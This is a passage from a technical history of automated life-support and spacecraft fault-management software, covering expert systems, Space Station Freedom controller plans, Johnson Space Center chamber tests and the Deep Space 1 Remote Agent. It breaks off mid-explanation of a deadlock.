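Software written before launch could have included commands for the engine firing. It could have included instructions for the adapter only if someone had foreseen three people breathing in the lunar module for four days, and the astronauts would still have had to build the adapter themselves.

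### How a rule-based expert system works

In the 1980s, NASA engineers tried to put diagnostic skill into software called rule-based expert systems. These systems have a list of facts, such as sensor readings, and a set of IF-THEN rules that engineers write after questioning experts. An inference engine finds rules whose conditions match the facts and adds their conclusions to the list, which may make further rules apply.

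For the carbon dioxide removal unit described earlier, three rules might be:

`R1: IF the heater is on AND the bed has warmed by less than 20 °C in 15 minutes THEN the heater has failed`

`R2: IF the software has opened the vacuum valve AND bed pressure is not falling THEN the vacuum valve is stuck`

`R3: IF the heater has failed OR the vacuum valve is stuck THEN stop the unit AND start the backup`

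The figures are illustrative. If the heater burns out, R1 adds the fact that it has failed, which triggers R3 to start the backup. This is forward chaining, which reasons from readings to conclusions. Backward chaining starts from a suspected fault, such as a stuck valve, and looks up the readings that would confirm it. *Expert Systems for Automated Maintenance of a Mars Oxygen Production System* (Ho, 1989) describes a prototype that used both methods for a plant that would make oxygen on Mars.

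Suppose moisture has reduced the capacity of the unit's zeolite. The heater warms the bed, the valve opens and the pressure falls, so no rule applies, but carbon dioxide builds up in the cabin. An engineer could add a fourth rule that diagnoses lost capacity when carbon dioxide has risen for two hours and no other fault is present. But that rule would also apply when the crew exercised together or a second crew arrived. Somebody has to think of each exception and add a condition for it.

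*Feasibility Of Expert Systems To Enhance Space Station Subsystem Controllers* (Malin and Lance, 1985) describes a NASA prototype that isolated and corrected faults in a regenerative carbon dioxide removal device. Malin and Lance built it with commercial software for writing expert systems and published another paper on it in 1986.

The engineers wanted software that could avoid an automatic shutdown of the unit, which required putting an expert's knowledge into a form a program could use. In *An Expert Systems Approach to Automated Fault Diagnostics*, Lance and Malin (1985) hoped that the new tools would make this work faster. Their prototype covered only one device, so it did not have to deal with faults that spread from one part of the life support system to another.

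### Four tiers for Space Station Freedom

Those faults mattered more for Space Station Freedom, the American station that NASA later redesigned as part of the ISS. A Kansas State University project, *Automation of closed environments in space for human comfort and safety*, describes plans for eight people to live aboard for 90 days without support from the ground.

The first large effort to automate the station's life support began with a network of small computers, described in *Automated Subsystems Control Development* (1985). The network was meant to run three linked processes that concentrated carbon dioxide, converted it and generated oxygen. Honeywell built the demonstration. According to Finn's *A Survey of Life Support System Automation and Control* (1993), the company tested its software on simulators of the three processes, then on the actual equipment.

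NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama started a broader project with Boeing and the University of Alabama in Huntsville to reduce the work of running life support, both for the crew and on the ground. The university team collected about 140 documents, interviewed engineers, scientists and doctors, and proposed a four-tier controller, which Finn describes.

| Tier | What it covers | Main duties |
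|---|---|---|
| System-level controller | The whole station | Connects life support with other systems and payloads, analyzes trends, handles faults that cross module boundaries |
| ECLSS manager | Life support in all pressurized modules | Coordinates the subsystems, monitors them, runs FDIR |
| Element-level controller | One module (an "element") | Coordinates the racks, checks equipment health, offers displays and manual overrides |
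| Rack-level controller | One equipment rack | Monitors and controls the machinery inside |

*Automation of the Environmental Control and Life Support System* (Dewberry and Carnes, 1990) traces one failure through the station's planned software, which was similarly layered. Suppose drinking-water unit A breaks down. A program that compares the unit's sensor readings with expected values detects the discrepancy and alerts the supervisor for that module. The supervisor starts unit B, puts unit A into a diagnostic mode and launches a separate program, which looks for the fault by sending test commands to unit A and checking the responses. People on the ground, and perhaps the crew, help this program identify the cause, and a recommended repair goes up to the station manager.

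This order makes the first response much easier to specify, because the supervisor can start unit B without knowing whether a pump, valve or sensor has failed in unit A. Choosing among causes is slower and happens after the crew has water again. Dewberry and Carnes expected the control loops to take 5 to 10 seconds and communication about 2, which left 3 to 8 seconds for noticing the fault and reconfiguring the equipment.

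Engineers working on power built testbeds. NASA's *Advancing Automation and Robotics Technology for the Space Station Freedom* (1992) describes one at Marshall used to develop autonomous monitoring, control and fault management for the electricity in the station's living and laboratory modules. Another project, at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio, combined an expert system for diagnosing power faults with a program that scheduled activities within the available power, and connected both to hardware that simulated a spacecraft's power network.

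### Why the project turned from rules to models

The software planned for controlling drinking water shows the weakness of rules in a real design. Dewberry's *The Environmental Control and Life Support System Advanced Automation Project* describes how the software filters the water again if its quality readings are outside their limits. If the same water fails a third time, the software removes it from the drinking supply.

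The rule protects the crew as long as the monitor detects the contaminant. But if a microbe or chemical that the filter cannot remove gets into the water, the software discards the water without finding the source, and the next batch may be contaminated too. Dewberry, an engineer at Marshall, wanted software that could look for the fault in the monitor, the filter, the equipment that collects humidity, the carbon dioxide converter or the cabin air. Any one or more of these five could be at fault, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible combinations.

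Dewberry and Carnes report that the team tried a rule-based prototype for the drinking-water system and found that a rule engine was not enough. The project therefore turned to model-based reasoning, in which the software diagnoses faults from a description of how the components work and connect.

Dewberry's later paper, *Space Station Freedom ECLSS*, gives an example of a fault whose diagnosis requires this knowledge. Microbes growing in a cabin air duct could upset the chemistry of the drinking water, because the equipment that removes humidity from the air feeds the water system. An engineer who looked only at the water equipment would not find the cause.

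For the carbon dioxide unit with the damp zeolite, part of the model could be a single equation. If air flows through at a rate Q, and the partial pressure of carbon dioxide falls from p₁ at the inlet to p₂ at the outlet, the unit removes

Q(p₁ − p₂)/RT

moles of the gas per unit of time. At 22 °C and a flow of 35 cubic metres an hour, a drop of 2 mmHg corresponds to about 4 kg a day, which is what four people exhale. If the drop shrinks to 1 mmHg at the same flow, the unit appears to be removing only 2 kg. Exercise cannot explain that, because it raises the level at the inlet, and a healthy bed would then show a larger drop.

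A faulty outlet sensor could also explain the reading, so the software predicts what would happen in each case. If the bed has lost half its capacity, carbon dioxide in the example cabin will rise by about 0.35 mmHg an hour, half the rate expected with no removal. If the sensor is wrong, the cabin level will stay steady. The software can reach the right conclusion without a rule about moisture, but it can't identify moisture as the cause unless the model includes the effect of water on zeolite.

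According to Jones, a 1992 paper by Williams on the same project argued that diagnosis based on recorded and predicted failures cannot discover failures caused by design errors or changes in the environment. Engineers write rules for faults that have happened or that they expect, and design errors are unexpected. A model describes what the equipment should do, so the software can detect a departure from it whatever the cause.

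The Marshall team had to consider the change to weightlessness. Dewberry warned that biological agents kept apart in ground tests by their different weights could behave unexpectedly in orbit. A model written on the ground might also leave out this effect, but engineers could correct its equations using readings from orbit.

Models also take a lot of work to write. Dewberry wanted equations for pressure, temperature, chemistry and microbes for every process, biological culture and crew member. Dewberry and Carnes advised starting early in the design because the work might be too expensive later. For known faults, rules can take less work. *Advanced Fault Management for the Space Station External Active Thermal Control System* (Morris, Hill and Robertson, 1992) combined the two methods on the station's external cooling system, using rules for faults that engineers had described and models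 for those they had not anticipated.

### Technical obstacles to supervisory control

Jones writes that NASA found supervisory control of the station's life support "infeasible" in the early 1990s, and elsewhere in the review he calls it "inadvisable". The Marshall project's records show that some obstacles were technical and predated the budget cut.

Dewberry and Carnes judged possible uses of advanced software by five criteria. The software had to save labor, be able to start on the ground and move aboard later, address a problem engineers understood well, do something ordinary programs could not, and rely on mature technology. Diagnosing faults within a subsystem met all five. Coordinating life support between modules and controlling flows between subsystems failed two, because the problem was "not well understood" and the team expected conventional programs with better instruments to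 handle the first version. Engineers planned to use later tests to work out what these functions would have to do.

NASA engineers and the developers of the life support system also disagreed about whether the station needed an overall controller. Dewberry reports that NASA hardware and control engineers worried that the planned controls ignored interactions in the air and water loops. The developers replied that the subsystems were isolated enough to need little or no overall control. Dewberry thought extended tests would settle this, since a loop could become unstable even when every subsystem in it was working properly.

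A supervisor would also have had little information to work with. In May 1990, Dewberry called the planned control "essentially open loop", because the equipment filtered water and air in batches and made little use of chemical or microbial measurements to adjust itself. The continuous water monitor measured total organic carbon but could not tell one organic compound from another. For more detail, the crew would have to take samples by hand, and a shuttle would return other samples to Earth about every 90 days.

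Even with better readings, a supervisor could have changed little, because most of the machinery could not vary its filters or the amounts of chemicals it added. Dewberry concluded that the kind of fully automated system he described "cannot be built today". Bishop and Boehm (1989) report in *Artificial Intelligence Application to Advanced ECLS Systems* that the station's preliminary design studies had already selected independent embedded controllers for the initial version.

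The coordination problem was still unsolved after the cut. Finn wrote in January 1993 that nobody had yet defined the system-level control problem well, because engineers were mostly testing the subsystems separately. More money in 1991 would have paid for combined tests, but finishing the supervisor would probably still have taken years.

### What the 1991 cut removed

Fault diagnosis had met all five of the project's criteria, but money and hardware mattered more. Designers had already reduced the station's scope in early 1990 to stay within limits on power and weight. That autumn, Congress ordered the programme to spend $8 billion less over five years, including a cut in the 1991 budget from $2.6 billion to $2.0 billion. NASA's *Advancing Automation and Robotics Technology for the Space Station Freedom* (1991), an advisory committee's report to Congress, records the consequences.

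The programme decided to move all automation to the ground "except for time critical functions". It reduced the station's standard data processors from 14 to 6, with little or no spare capacity. It also removed many sensors, which left only a minimal ability to detect, isolate and recover from faults aboard. The committee could not determine how the engineers had chosen which sensors to keep.

The rule about time-critical functions suits a station near Earth, where ground controllers can look into slower faults with hardly any delay. The committee accepted the move for the assembly phase, but its main objection was that it might become permanent. The programme can move software to the station later, but adding the missing sensors could cost too much. Without them, it would have to pay a large ground staff and keep it technically competent for the station's planned 30 years.

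It is less certain that diagnosis would have worked aboard the station without the cut. The team that rated it ready was proposing to build it, and in February 1990 its model-based prototype had not yet run with the actual water equipment. According to Jones, NASA engineers removed a fault-diagnosis requirement from the station's water recovery specification in 2006 because they found it too difficult to implement.

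Jones also gives a reason the automation did not return after the immediate budget crisis had passed. Car makers developed advanced controls over decades of competing designs and about a billion vehicles, while NASA had one operating life support system of this kind and little money to redesign it. He also cites a 2003 paper in which he and Boulanger argued that simple controls are adequate for life support and that advanced ones add complexity without clearly improving reliability.

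The committee reported in 1992 that the programme had no plan to bring the automation back aboard. The control center planned to run expert systems alongside live operations to check them before relying on them, a practice now called shadow mode, but the committee saw no evidence of long-term funding. Marshall's power software would also go into the control centers first, if money became available.

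Some onboard automation survived. *A Review of Space Station ECLSS/ITCS Automation* (Hartung and Moore, 1995) describes real-time control functions still planned for life support and internal cooling. But ground controllers still sent most of the commands to the station's life support equipment by following standard written procedures, while some onboard software handled safety, according to *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007).

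## 1995 to 2005: life-support software that ran ground tests for months

While NASA planned to run most of the station's life support from the ground, a team at its Johnson Space Center in Houston was putting similar equipment under software control in test chambers. The team's first software, in 1995, only monitored conditions and raised warnings while one man spent 15 days breathing oxygen from a chamber of wheat. By 2002, the team's software had run a water recovery system around the clock for 16 months.

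The team used 3T ("three tiers"), an architecture from robotics. The robots it had controlled had never run for more than a few hours at a time, according to Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System: Three years in the Trenches*.

### The three layers

The bottom layer of 3T does continuous control, much like the standard industrial controllers of 1966. The middle layer, the sequencer, turns a goal into steps. The top layer, a planner, decides what the equipment and crew should do over days or weeks.

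| Layer | What engineers write for it | What it does when something fails |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Small programs that read sensors, operate devices and hold values steady | Reports that it has lost the state it was supposed to maintain |
| Sequencer | A library of procedures, each with one or more methods and the conditions for using them | Tries another method, and if none works, puts the equipment in a safe state |
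| Planner | Goals, resources, time limits and the activities that can achieve each goal | Makes a new plan |

The developers call the principle in the last column "cognizant failure", meaning that each layer has to detect when it has failed and pass the problem to the layer above. This reduces what the engineers must anticipate. If a valve does not move, the sequencer can try another route whether the motor, the wiring or the position sensor is at fault, but the engineers still have to provide that route.

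### One gas transfer through all three layers

In 1997 the team used 3T in a test in which two men and two women lived in a closed chamber for 91 days. Machinery recycled enough air for three of them, and wheat in a separate chamber recycled enough for the fourth. The software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew chamber, the wheat chamber, an airlock and several pressurized tanks. It also managed an incinerator for solid waste, which used oxygen and produced carbon dioxide.

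*Activity Planning for Long Duration Space Missions*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, describes the planner's typical four-day cycle. For two days, the wheat converted the crew's carbon dioxide into oxygen, which the software returned to them. For one day, the oxygen went into a tank for the incinerator. On the remaining day, the software circulated the incinerator's exhaust over the wheat, which absorbed the carbon dioxide.

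Suppose the cycle has reached a day when the crew receives the oxygen. The planner puts that activity on the sequencer's list of tasks. The sequencer finds a procedure in its library whose stated result matches the activity, and breaks it down until it reaches single actions, such as turning one valve. Bonasso and colleagues print the valve procedure from their later water system. In plain words, it comes to this:

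`IF the valve is already in the right position THEN finish`

`OTHERWISE send the command AND wait for the sensor to confirm the new position`

`IF no confirmation arrives before the time limit THEN report failure`

The command activates a skill, which sends the electrical signal to the valve. When the sensor confirms the new position, the sequencer records the step as done and starts the next one. The planner monitors these records to check whether the transfer is going as planned.

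The planner also handled slower changes. Wheat's oxygen output varies by a factor of two over its life of about 90 days, so the planner scheduled plantings about 20 days apart. With four ages of wheat growing at once, total oxygen output stayed close to what one person needs.

People did the planting and harvesting. While they were in the wheat chamber, the sequencer stopped removing oxygen and adding carbon dioxide, because the planner had signaled that someone was inside. The designers had to anticipate that a routine gas transfer could harm a person even when all the equipment was working.

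### What the crewed test showed

The software ran for 73 days in a row "with minimal human intervention" (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian, 2001, *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats*). The developers intended it to handle normal operation and the anomalies they expected, and to leave new or exceptional situations to the crew (Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues, 1998, *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats*).

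People also had tasks within the plan. For example, someone tested stored gas for contamination, and the software used or vented the gas depending on the result.

*Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) lists the unplanned interventions in this test and the later water test. Computers failed, networks performed badly and data arrived corrupted. Wheat crops died because nutrients leached away, so people planted extra crops and adjusted the nutrients by hand. The developers found that biological equipment was more likely than physical and chemical equipment to behave unexpectedly.

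The 73 days are good evidence that software could carry out a routine its designers understood. They are weaker evidence that it could be left alone, because other equipment in the test was not automated and staff worked three eight-hour shifts throughout, so somebody was always awake nearby. The software also managed only the movement of gases and the incinerator, a small part of a ship's life support.

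### Sixteen months of water recovery

Staff no longer had to work a night shift during the water test. The plant was the four-stage system described earlier, which treated volunteers' urine and washing water with a biological stage, reverse osmosis, an evaporator and a final cleaning stage. The software handled about 200 sensors and actuators.

Writing the first version took about four and a half months, roughly a month for each stage and two weeks to test the stages together. The engineers first ran their procedures on simple simulations, which they could show to the water specialists on a laptop and correct before the hardware existed.

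All four stages were running by January 2001. At first, someone had to stay overnight and at weekends, but nobody had to from February 2001 until the test ended in April 2002. Bonasso and colleagues report that the software ran unattended for 98.75 per cent of the test period, or 6,684 of 6,768 hours. Since 6,768 hours is 282 days, the figure seems to cover only the formal test, which restarted in March 2001 and ended that December.

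Even during "unattended" operation, an engineer checked the data every six hours, including weekends, and the laboratory had staff during the day.

The plant coped with some failures without a specific plan for them, because each stage reacted mainly to the water that reached it. If high pressure shut down the reverse osmosis unit, the evaporator ran out of brine and went into standby, the final stage stopped when its water ran out, and the biological stage slowed its feed pump to zero as its outlet tank filled. These local rules stopped the whole plant safely, so the engineers didn't have to write a procedure for every combination of stages. Stopping is acceptable for water recovery because a crew can store water, but it isn't acceptable for carbon dioxide removal.

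Connecting the stages also made some procedures longer. When the evaporator ran alone, the procedure for the pump that empties its tank had two methods. Connecting the evaporator to the rest of the plant required rewriting those two and adding five more. Each method corresponds roughly to one state of the system, so the number of states the procedure had to cover rose from about two to about seven.

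### The faults nobody had foreseen

The first serious failure came from the controller's own hardware, in the spring of 2000, when only the first two stages were running. A failing power supply made the computers reset, which set the pump speeds to zero. The resets happened after the last check at about 11 pm. The microbes in the biological stage die after five or six hours without fresh feed water, and the staff found the colonies dead in the morning. Recovering from the first loss took two weeks.

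After more resets, the water team switched the software off and ran both stages by hand, because they thought the controller was more likely to fail than the pumps. The engineers replaced the power supply, but the water team waited another two weeks before using the software again. They kept people on watch until the software caught a real fault, a broken pump, two weeks later.

The second failure started with corrupted data on the network, which occurred about every six weeks. The bad data stopped the sequencer. Its unread messages then piled up for about an hour until the message server crashed, which made the skills layer fail too. The pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. In one case, a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the final stage's filter beds, which the staff had to repack by hand. In another, the reverse osmosis unit sucked air into its membranes and ruined them.

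Cognizant failure did not help here, because the layer that should have responded to the failure had itself stopped. The engineers added a watchdog timer to each stage. If a stage's skills received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, they put that stage in a protected state, which for the evaporator meant turning off the heaters and the outlet pump. Bonasso and colleagues report that the timers protected the plant from network failures for the rest of the test. The engineers could write this rule without predicting corrupted data, because it applied whenever the sequencer stopped communicating, whatever the reason.

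Other problems developed slowly. The final stage kept a running average of the organic carbon in the clean water. When the quality was too low, it diverted the water back for reprocessing and stopped updating the average. This hardly mattered while the diversions were short. As the membranes and the evaporator's wicks aged, the diversions became longer and the average became less accurate. The final stage could not correct it because the flow readings it needed were on a different computer. The engineers moved the calculation to the sequencer, which had access to data from both computers.

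Some devices also took several seconds longer to start as they aged. They exceeded the time limits in the procedures, so the software reported failures in equipment that still worked. All the software the team installed leaked memory, meaning it kept small amounts of memory it no longer needed. The leaks caused trouble only after weeks of running, so short tests had not revealed them.

Halfway through the test, staff had to clear tubes in the biological stage by hand, which lowered the pressure and triggered an automatic shutdown. The engineers added a setting, similar to the repair lock in the carbon dioxide specification discussed earlier, that staff could switch on before clearing the tubes. With the setting on, the software still gave the warning but did not shut the stage down. The software cancelled the setting after twenty minutes in case staff forgot to switch it off.

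The developers considered their best result to be a scheduler that cleared the same tubes. Microbes grew on the walls and narrowed the tubes, and the staff had to blow the growth off with air more and more often, eventually at night and at weekends. The engineers wrote the scheduler after the water team asked for help. It checked the pressures every hour and cleared the tube that needed it most. By the end it was clearing one tube an hour, day and night. A few tubes still needed work by hand, but the developers say the biological stage would not have lasted beyond the first half of the test without the scheduler.

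### How much of this would carry over to space

The test supports delegating slow, familiar operations, but it also shows how much the software depended on people who could change it. Hardware failures stopped the plant about 25 times in a year, and power cuts stopped it five or six times. The team replaced almost every computer in the control system. At that rate of hardware failure, a three-year voyage would have about 75 stops, and the crew would have to make each repair with the spares on board. That number is probably too high, because flight hardware should be more reliable than experimental equipment, but the astronauts would also have other work.

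Some of the engineers' help could still come from Earth. The sequencer could accept new procedures while it was running. A delay of 44 minutes does not matter for a problem that develops over weeks. The engineers on call already read data remotely, although they could not send commands from outside the laboratory. But engineers on Earth could not do the work of the staff who repacked filter beds, recalibrated instruments and cleared tubes by hand.

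Slow detection of failures in the plant also did little harm. A failure after the 11 pm check could go unnoticed for five or six hours, and the usual loss was a colony of microbes. In the example cabin from the first section, though, five hours without carbon dioxide removal would raise the carbon dioxide level by about 3.5 mmHg, more than NASA's entire limit for normal operation.

Most importantly, the developers changed the software during the test, adding watchdog timers, a new carbon calculation, a tube scheduler and a way to restart from its last recorded state. Its good record late in the test came after they had corrected it in response to real losses. A crew leaving for Mars would need those corrections before launch, so tests like this one are useful mainly for finding them. A different plant would presumably need different corrections.

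### What the developers said was missing by 2005

In 2001 Kortenkamp and colleagues wrote that this kind of controller works well when operations are routine and properly coded, but fails in situations that nobody has coded by hand. Programmers and specialists then have to add the missing information, at considerable expense. The developers suggested machine learning as a remedy.

Four years later, *Planner-Based Control of Advanced Life Support Systems* (Muscettola, Kortenkamp and colleagues, 2005) reported that these controllers could not yet deal convincingly with several interacting subsystems at once, did not coordinate long-term resource use with the planning of mission activities, and had not demonstrated effective recovery from significant anomalies.

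The two tests support this. The water plant worked partly because its stages interacted little, and neither test put air, water and power under one controller. In the crewed test, the planner planned a few days ahead for gases and a few weeks ahead for wheat. In the water test, the engineers mostly did the top layer's job themselves. After a serious fault, the software usually put equipment in a safe state and waited for someone to repair it.

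Muscettola and colleagues proposed using planning at every level of control, with software derived from the Remote Agent. Biswas and colleagues instead wanted to combine 3T with controllers from Vanderbilt University that used mathematical models of the equipment. They argued that 3T lacked the models needed to use scarce resources efficiently, while the Vanderbilt controllers lacked the step-by-step procedures needed for repairs and other special tasks.

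The model-based half had some success in simulation. In a simulated 90-day stay on the Moon by four people, the controllers made the drinking water last. The store fell from 650 litres to 150, enough for about 27 more days at that rate. Kortenkamp and colleagues' paper on health management reports a separate simulation in which a partly blocked pipe raised flow resistance by 35 per cent. The software identified the blockage in 30 seconds and kept performance within 1 per cent of normal by changing how long the reverse osmosis unit spent in each mode. Both results are promising, the first for managing long-term resources and the second for recovering from faults, but the model already included the blocked pipe as a fault.

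Biswas and colleagues also wrote a scenario showing what the combined system should do. On day ten of a lunar stay, the software finds a leak and a blockage in the carbon dioxide removal unit. The planner proposes a two-day repair and moves a spacewalk from day 18 to day 20. The habitat's commander objects because the spacewalk includes a communications experiment that depends on the positions of the Earth and Moon, a constraint nobody had given the planner. The planner then keeps the spacewalk on day 18, postpones the repair until after the spacewalk, and cancels the crew's exercise until then.

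The commander's objection adds a constraint missing from the specification, but the new plan depends on the accuracy of the planner's figures. By NASA's figures, cancelling exercise reduces the crew's carbon dioxide output by only about an eighth. If the unit had barely been keeping up and lost more than an eighth of its capacity before day 18, carbon dioxide would build up even though the crew had followed the plan.

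### Designing the hardware and the control software together

Some of the software's limits came from decisions about hardware. Bonasso and colleagues describe a 1999 meeting at which the water team chose pumps that could not report their speed, because one alternative could not work at the required pressure and another cost too much. The software had to infer from pressure readings whether a pump had responded to a command, which took three to five minutes. The engineers calculated that this delay was harmless, but on a faster system the same choice could rule out automatic control.

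In 2005, Kortenkamp and colleagues argued for designing the controller and the life support system together, because it allows much smaller storage tanks. Better control smooths out the swings in supply and demand that the tanks would otherwise absorb. Smaller tanks reduce launch mass, but with less stored air and water, people have less time to respond when the controller fails. The ship would therefore depend more on its software, and its designers would have to decide how much of the saved mass to use for reserves.

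*System Engineering and Integration of Controls for Advanced Life Support* (Overland, Hoo and Ciskowski, 2006) reviewed earlier work, including the sixteen-month test, and concluded that it had controlled the equipment but not the process. Equipment control means, for example, turning a valve correctly, while process control means keeping the water within its limits when the incoming water or the microbes change. The criticism is partly fair, because the software held tank levels steady by itself, but people needed a week and a half of trials to find out that the membranes had to be cleaned every four cycles instead of every eight.

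According to Overland and colleagues, standard control methods work only if a process is stable, controllable and observable. A stable process stays in equilibrium when nothing disturbs it. A controllable one has settings that can bring it back to its target, and an observable one has sensors that can show its state. All three properties depend on the hardware, so if one is missing, the designers may have to add a pipe, a valve or a sensor.

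These properties can disappear when two processes are connected, even if each has them separately. Suppose two reactors feed each other, and let x and y be how far each is from its target. In a simple illustration with time in hours,

dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = −y + 2x

If y stays at zero, x shrinks by 63 per cent every hour, so the first reactor is stable by itself, and so is the second. But if both are off target by the same amount, each equation becomes dx/dt = x, and the error grows by a factor of 2.7 every hour. Two teams could miss this even if each tested its own reactor thoroughly.

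Overland and colleagues worked with two real bioreactors for water, only one of which was stable without control. Their analysis showed that the available settings could not fully control the state of the connected pair. The team began redesigning the unstable reactor to give its controller more settings to adjust.

NASA usually has separate contractors build the subsystems, often at different times, from separate requirements and a description of the interfaces. Overland and colleagues set out to find what to require of each contractor so that the finished controllers would work together. They found that engineers could not write such requirements one subsystem at a time without a design for the whole. They concluded that engineers should reverse NASA's usual order by designing the control of the whole system first and deriving the hardware requirements from it.

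## 1993 to 2012: robotic spacecraft that reason from models, and the cost of fault protection

The water team in Houston could correct its software whenever the plant went wrong, but engineers who build robotic probes have to find most errors before launch. Their test records therefore show which errors tend to get past a specification. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing the software of two probes, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz counted 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

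### Where the errors came from

Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the flaw in the development process that made the mistake likely. For example, if the software for a carbon dioxide unit opens the vacuum valve at the wrong moment, the programmer may have misunderstood what a pressure sensor measures, perhaps because the hardware team replaced the sensor without telling anyone. Correcting the program would not prevent a similar error the next time the hardware changes.

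In roughly half the cases (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo), the software performed a required function incorrectly. In others, it lacked a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable, or used a wrong limit. Wrong limits and conditions were especially dangerous, since 73 per cent of them were safety-related. The remaining faults were in the interfaces between the software and other parts of the spacecraft.

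The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. The other faults arose mainly because developers had not recognized or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related cases of this kind, the requirement was missing. Errors that did not affect safety more often began in the design phase.

The sample is limited because it contains only errors that testing revealed, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2023, NASA reviewed 55 aerospace software incidents and attributed 40 per cent of them to missing code. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, also report that spacecraft engineers keep discovering requirements after the software is in use.

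Among other remedies, Lutz recommended models that predict the values a system could produce, as well as those its designers allow. Model-based diagnosis, which engineers had already proposed for Space Station Freedom, uses such predictions to find faults.

### Diagnosing a pump, a valve and two sensors

In an example cooling line, coolant flows from a pump past a pressure sensor, through a valve and past a flow sensor. The engineers list each part's possible modes, how the part behaves in each mode, and how likely each mode is. The probabilities here are illustrative.

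| Part | Mode | Probability | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Working | 0.99 | Pushes coolant when on |
| Pump | Stopped | 0.01 | Produces no pressure or flow |
| Valve | Working | 0.99 | Opens and closes on command |
| Valve | Stuck closed | 0.005 | Blocks the flow |
| Valve | Stuck open | 0.005 | Lets coolant through |
| Pressure sensor | Working | 0.998 | Reports the true pressure |
| Pressure sensor | Dead | 0.002 | Reads zero |
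| Flow sensor | Working | 0.98 | Reports the true flow |
| Flow sensor | Dead | 0.02 | Reads zero |

The engineers also describe how the parts affect each other. When the pump runs with the valve open, pressure and flow are normal, but when it runs with the valve closed, pressure is high and nothing flows.

There are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations of modes. Suppose the software has switched the pump on and opened the valve, but both sensors read zero. The diagnosis engine starts with the likeliest combination, in which everything works. The model then predicts normal pressure and flow, which contradicts the readings, so the engine works out which assumptions cause each contradiction:

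- A running pump produces normal or high pressure wherever the valve is. The pump and the pressure sensor therefore cannot both be working.
- A running pump and an open valve produce flow. The pump, the valve and the flow sensor therefore cannot all be working.

Any correct diagnosis has to resolve both contradictions. The most likely single fault is a dead flow sensor, but that doesn't explain the zero pressure, so the engine skips it. The engine then considers the next most likely fault, a stopped pump, which explains both readings.

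The engine can also calculate how far to trust this answer. All 12 combinations with a stopped pump fit the readings, and their probabilities add up to 0.01. If the pump is working, the pressure sensor must be dead, and either the valve must be stuck closed or the flow sensor must be dead too. The probability of that is

0.99 × 0.002 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 0.00005

The probability that the pump has stopped is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00005), or about 99.5 per cent. To choose a repair, the engine uses the same model to look for commands that would restore the flow. If the line has a backup pump, the engine starts it.

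Ruling out combinations in this way matters more as the system grows. The 60-component system described earlier, with four states per component, has 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶, combinations. Engineers need to describe only the 240 component states and the connections between components, and the engine works out the combinations it needs. This is the main way the approach saves work compared with writing a response for every situation, but it depends on an adequate list of modes.

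### When the true fault is not in the model

Suppose the pipe bursts just downstream of the pump. The pump keeps running, but the coolant escapes before it reaches either sensor, so both read zero. The engine again concludes with 99.5 per cent confidence that the pump has stopped, because nobody included a burst pipe in the model. It starts the backup pump, which pushes more coolant out of the hole.

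The readings remain at zero. If the backup is as reliable as the main pump and fails independently, the engine's most probable explanation is now that both pumps have stopped. This diagnosis is also wrong, though its probability, about 67 per cent, is lower than that of the previous one.

A fault outside the model can also produce readings that no combination explains. If the pressure sensor drifts upward, it may show high pressure while the flow is normal. In this model, high pressure requires a closed valve, and a closed valve prevents flow. The engine can detect that something is wrong but cannot diagnose it.

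Designers can add an "unknown" mode to each part, with a low probability and no prescribed behavior. An unknown fault in the pump, the valve or the pressure sensor would then explain the odd readings, but one in the flow sensor alone would not, so the crew would have three parts to inspect instead of four. The engine still couldn't choose a repair, because the model doesn't describe what an unknown fault does.

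The unknown mode does not help diagnose the burst pipe, because the pipe is not in the model. If each unknown mode has a probability of 0.0001, the stopped pump also remains about a hundred times more likely than any of them. To diagnose the leak, the engineers would have to add the pipe to the model, and preferably a sensor for the coolant tank level. A model reduces the number of combinations engineers must consider, but they still have to anticipate the burst pipe.

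### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA flew a diagnosis engine of this kind in 1999, as part of the Remote Agent software on the Deep Space 1 probe. *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* (Frost, 2011) describes the software's three parts as a planner, an executive and a model-based system for identifying and changing the spacecraft's modes.

The planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule within limits on time and resources. The executive carried out the schedule by running many tasks at once and sending commands to the equipment. The diagnosis engine, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with its model and recommended repairs. If a repair failed or took too long, the executive could request a new schedule from the planner. This design resembles the three layers that controlled the test chambers in Houston, with a model for diagnosis added.

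According to Frost, the Remote Agent ran the spacecraft autonomously for 29 hours and responded to real failures and to ones the team simulated by feeding the software false readings. When a camera appeared to be stuck on, the planner made a new plan that allowed for it. When an electronics unit stopped communicating, the software restored contact by resetting it. When a sensor gave a false reading for a switch, Livingstone diagnosed a sensor fault and left the switch alone. When a small thruster appeared to be stuck shut, the software changed to a way of steering that did not need it.

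These were useful tests of a whole chain of decisions, from a sensor reading to a repair. But the engineers had chosen the simulated faults, and the models had been written to diagnose them, so the experiment provides much weaker evidence about faults like the burst pipe.

### The deadlock

The experiment began on 17 May 1999. The next day, controllers noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the probe's ion engine when the plan required it. Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for the other, a condition called deadlock, so neither could continue. The controllers stopped the Remote Agent, although the probe was healthy.

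The cause was a gap between checking for news and going to sleep. A task in the executive had two instructions, which in plain words were:

`IF nothing has changed since the last check`

`THEN sleep until a signal arrives`

These instructions work if the change comes before the check or after the task has gone to sleep. The failure needs a particular order:

1. Task A checks and finds that nothing has changed.
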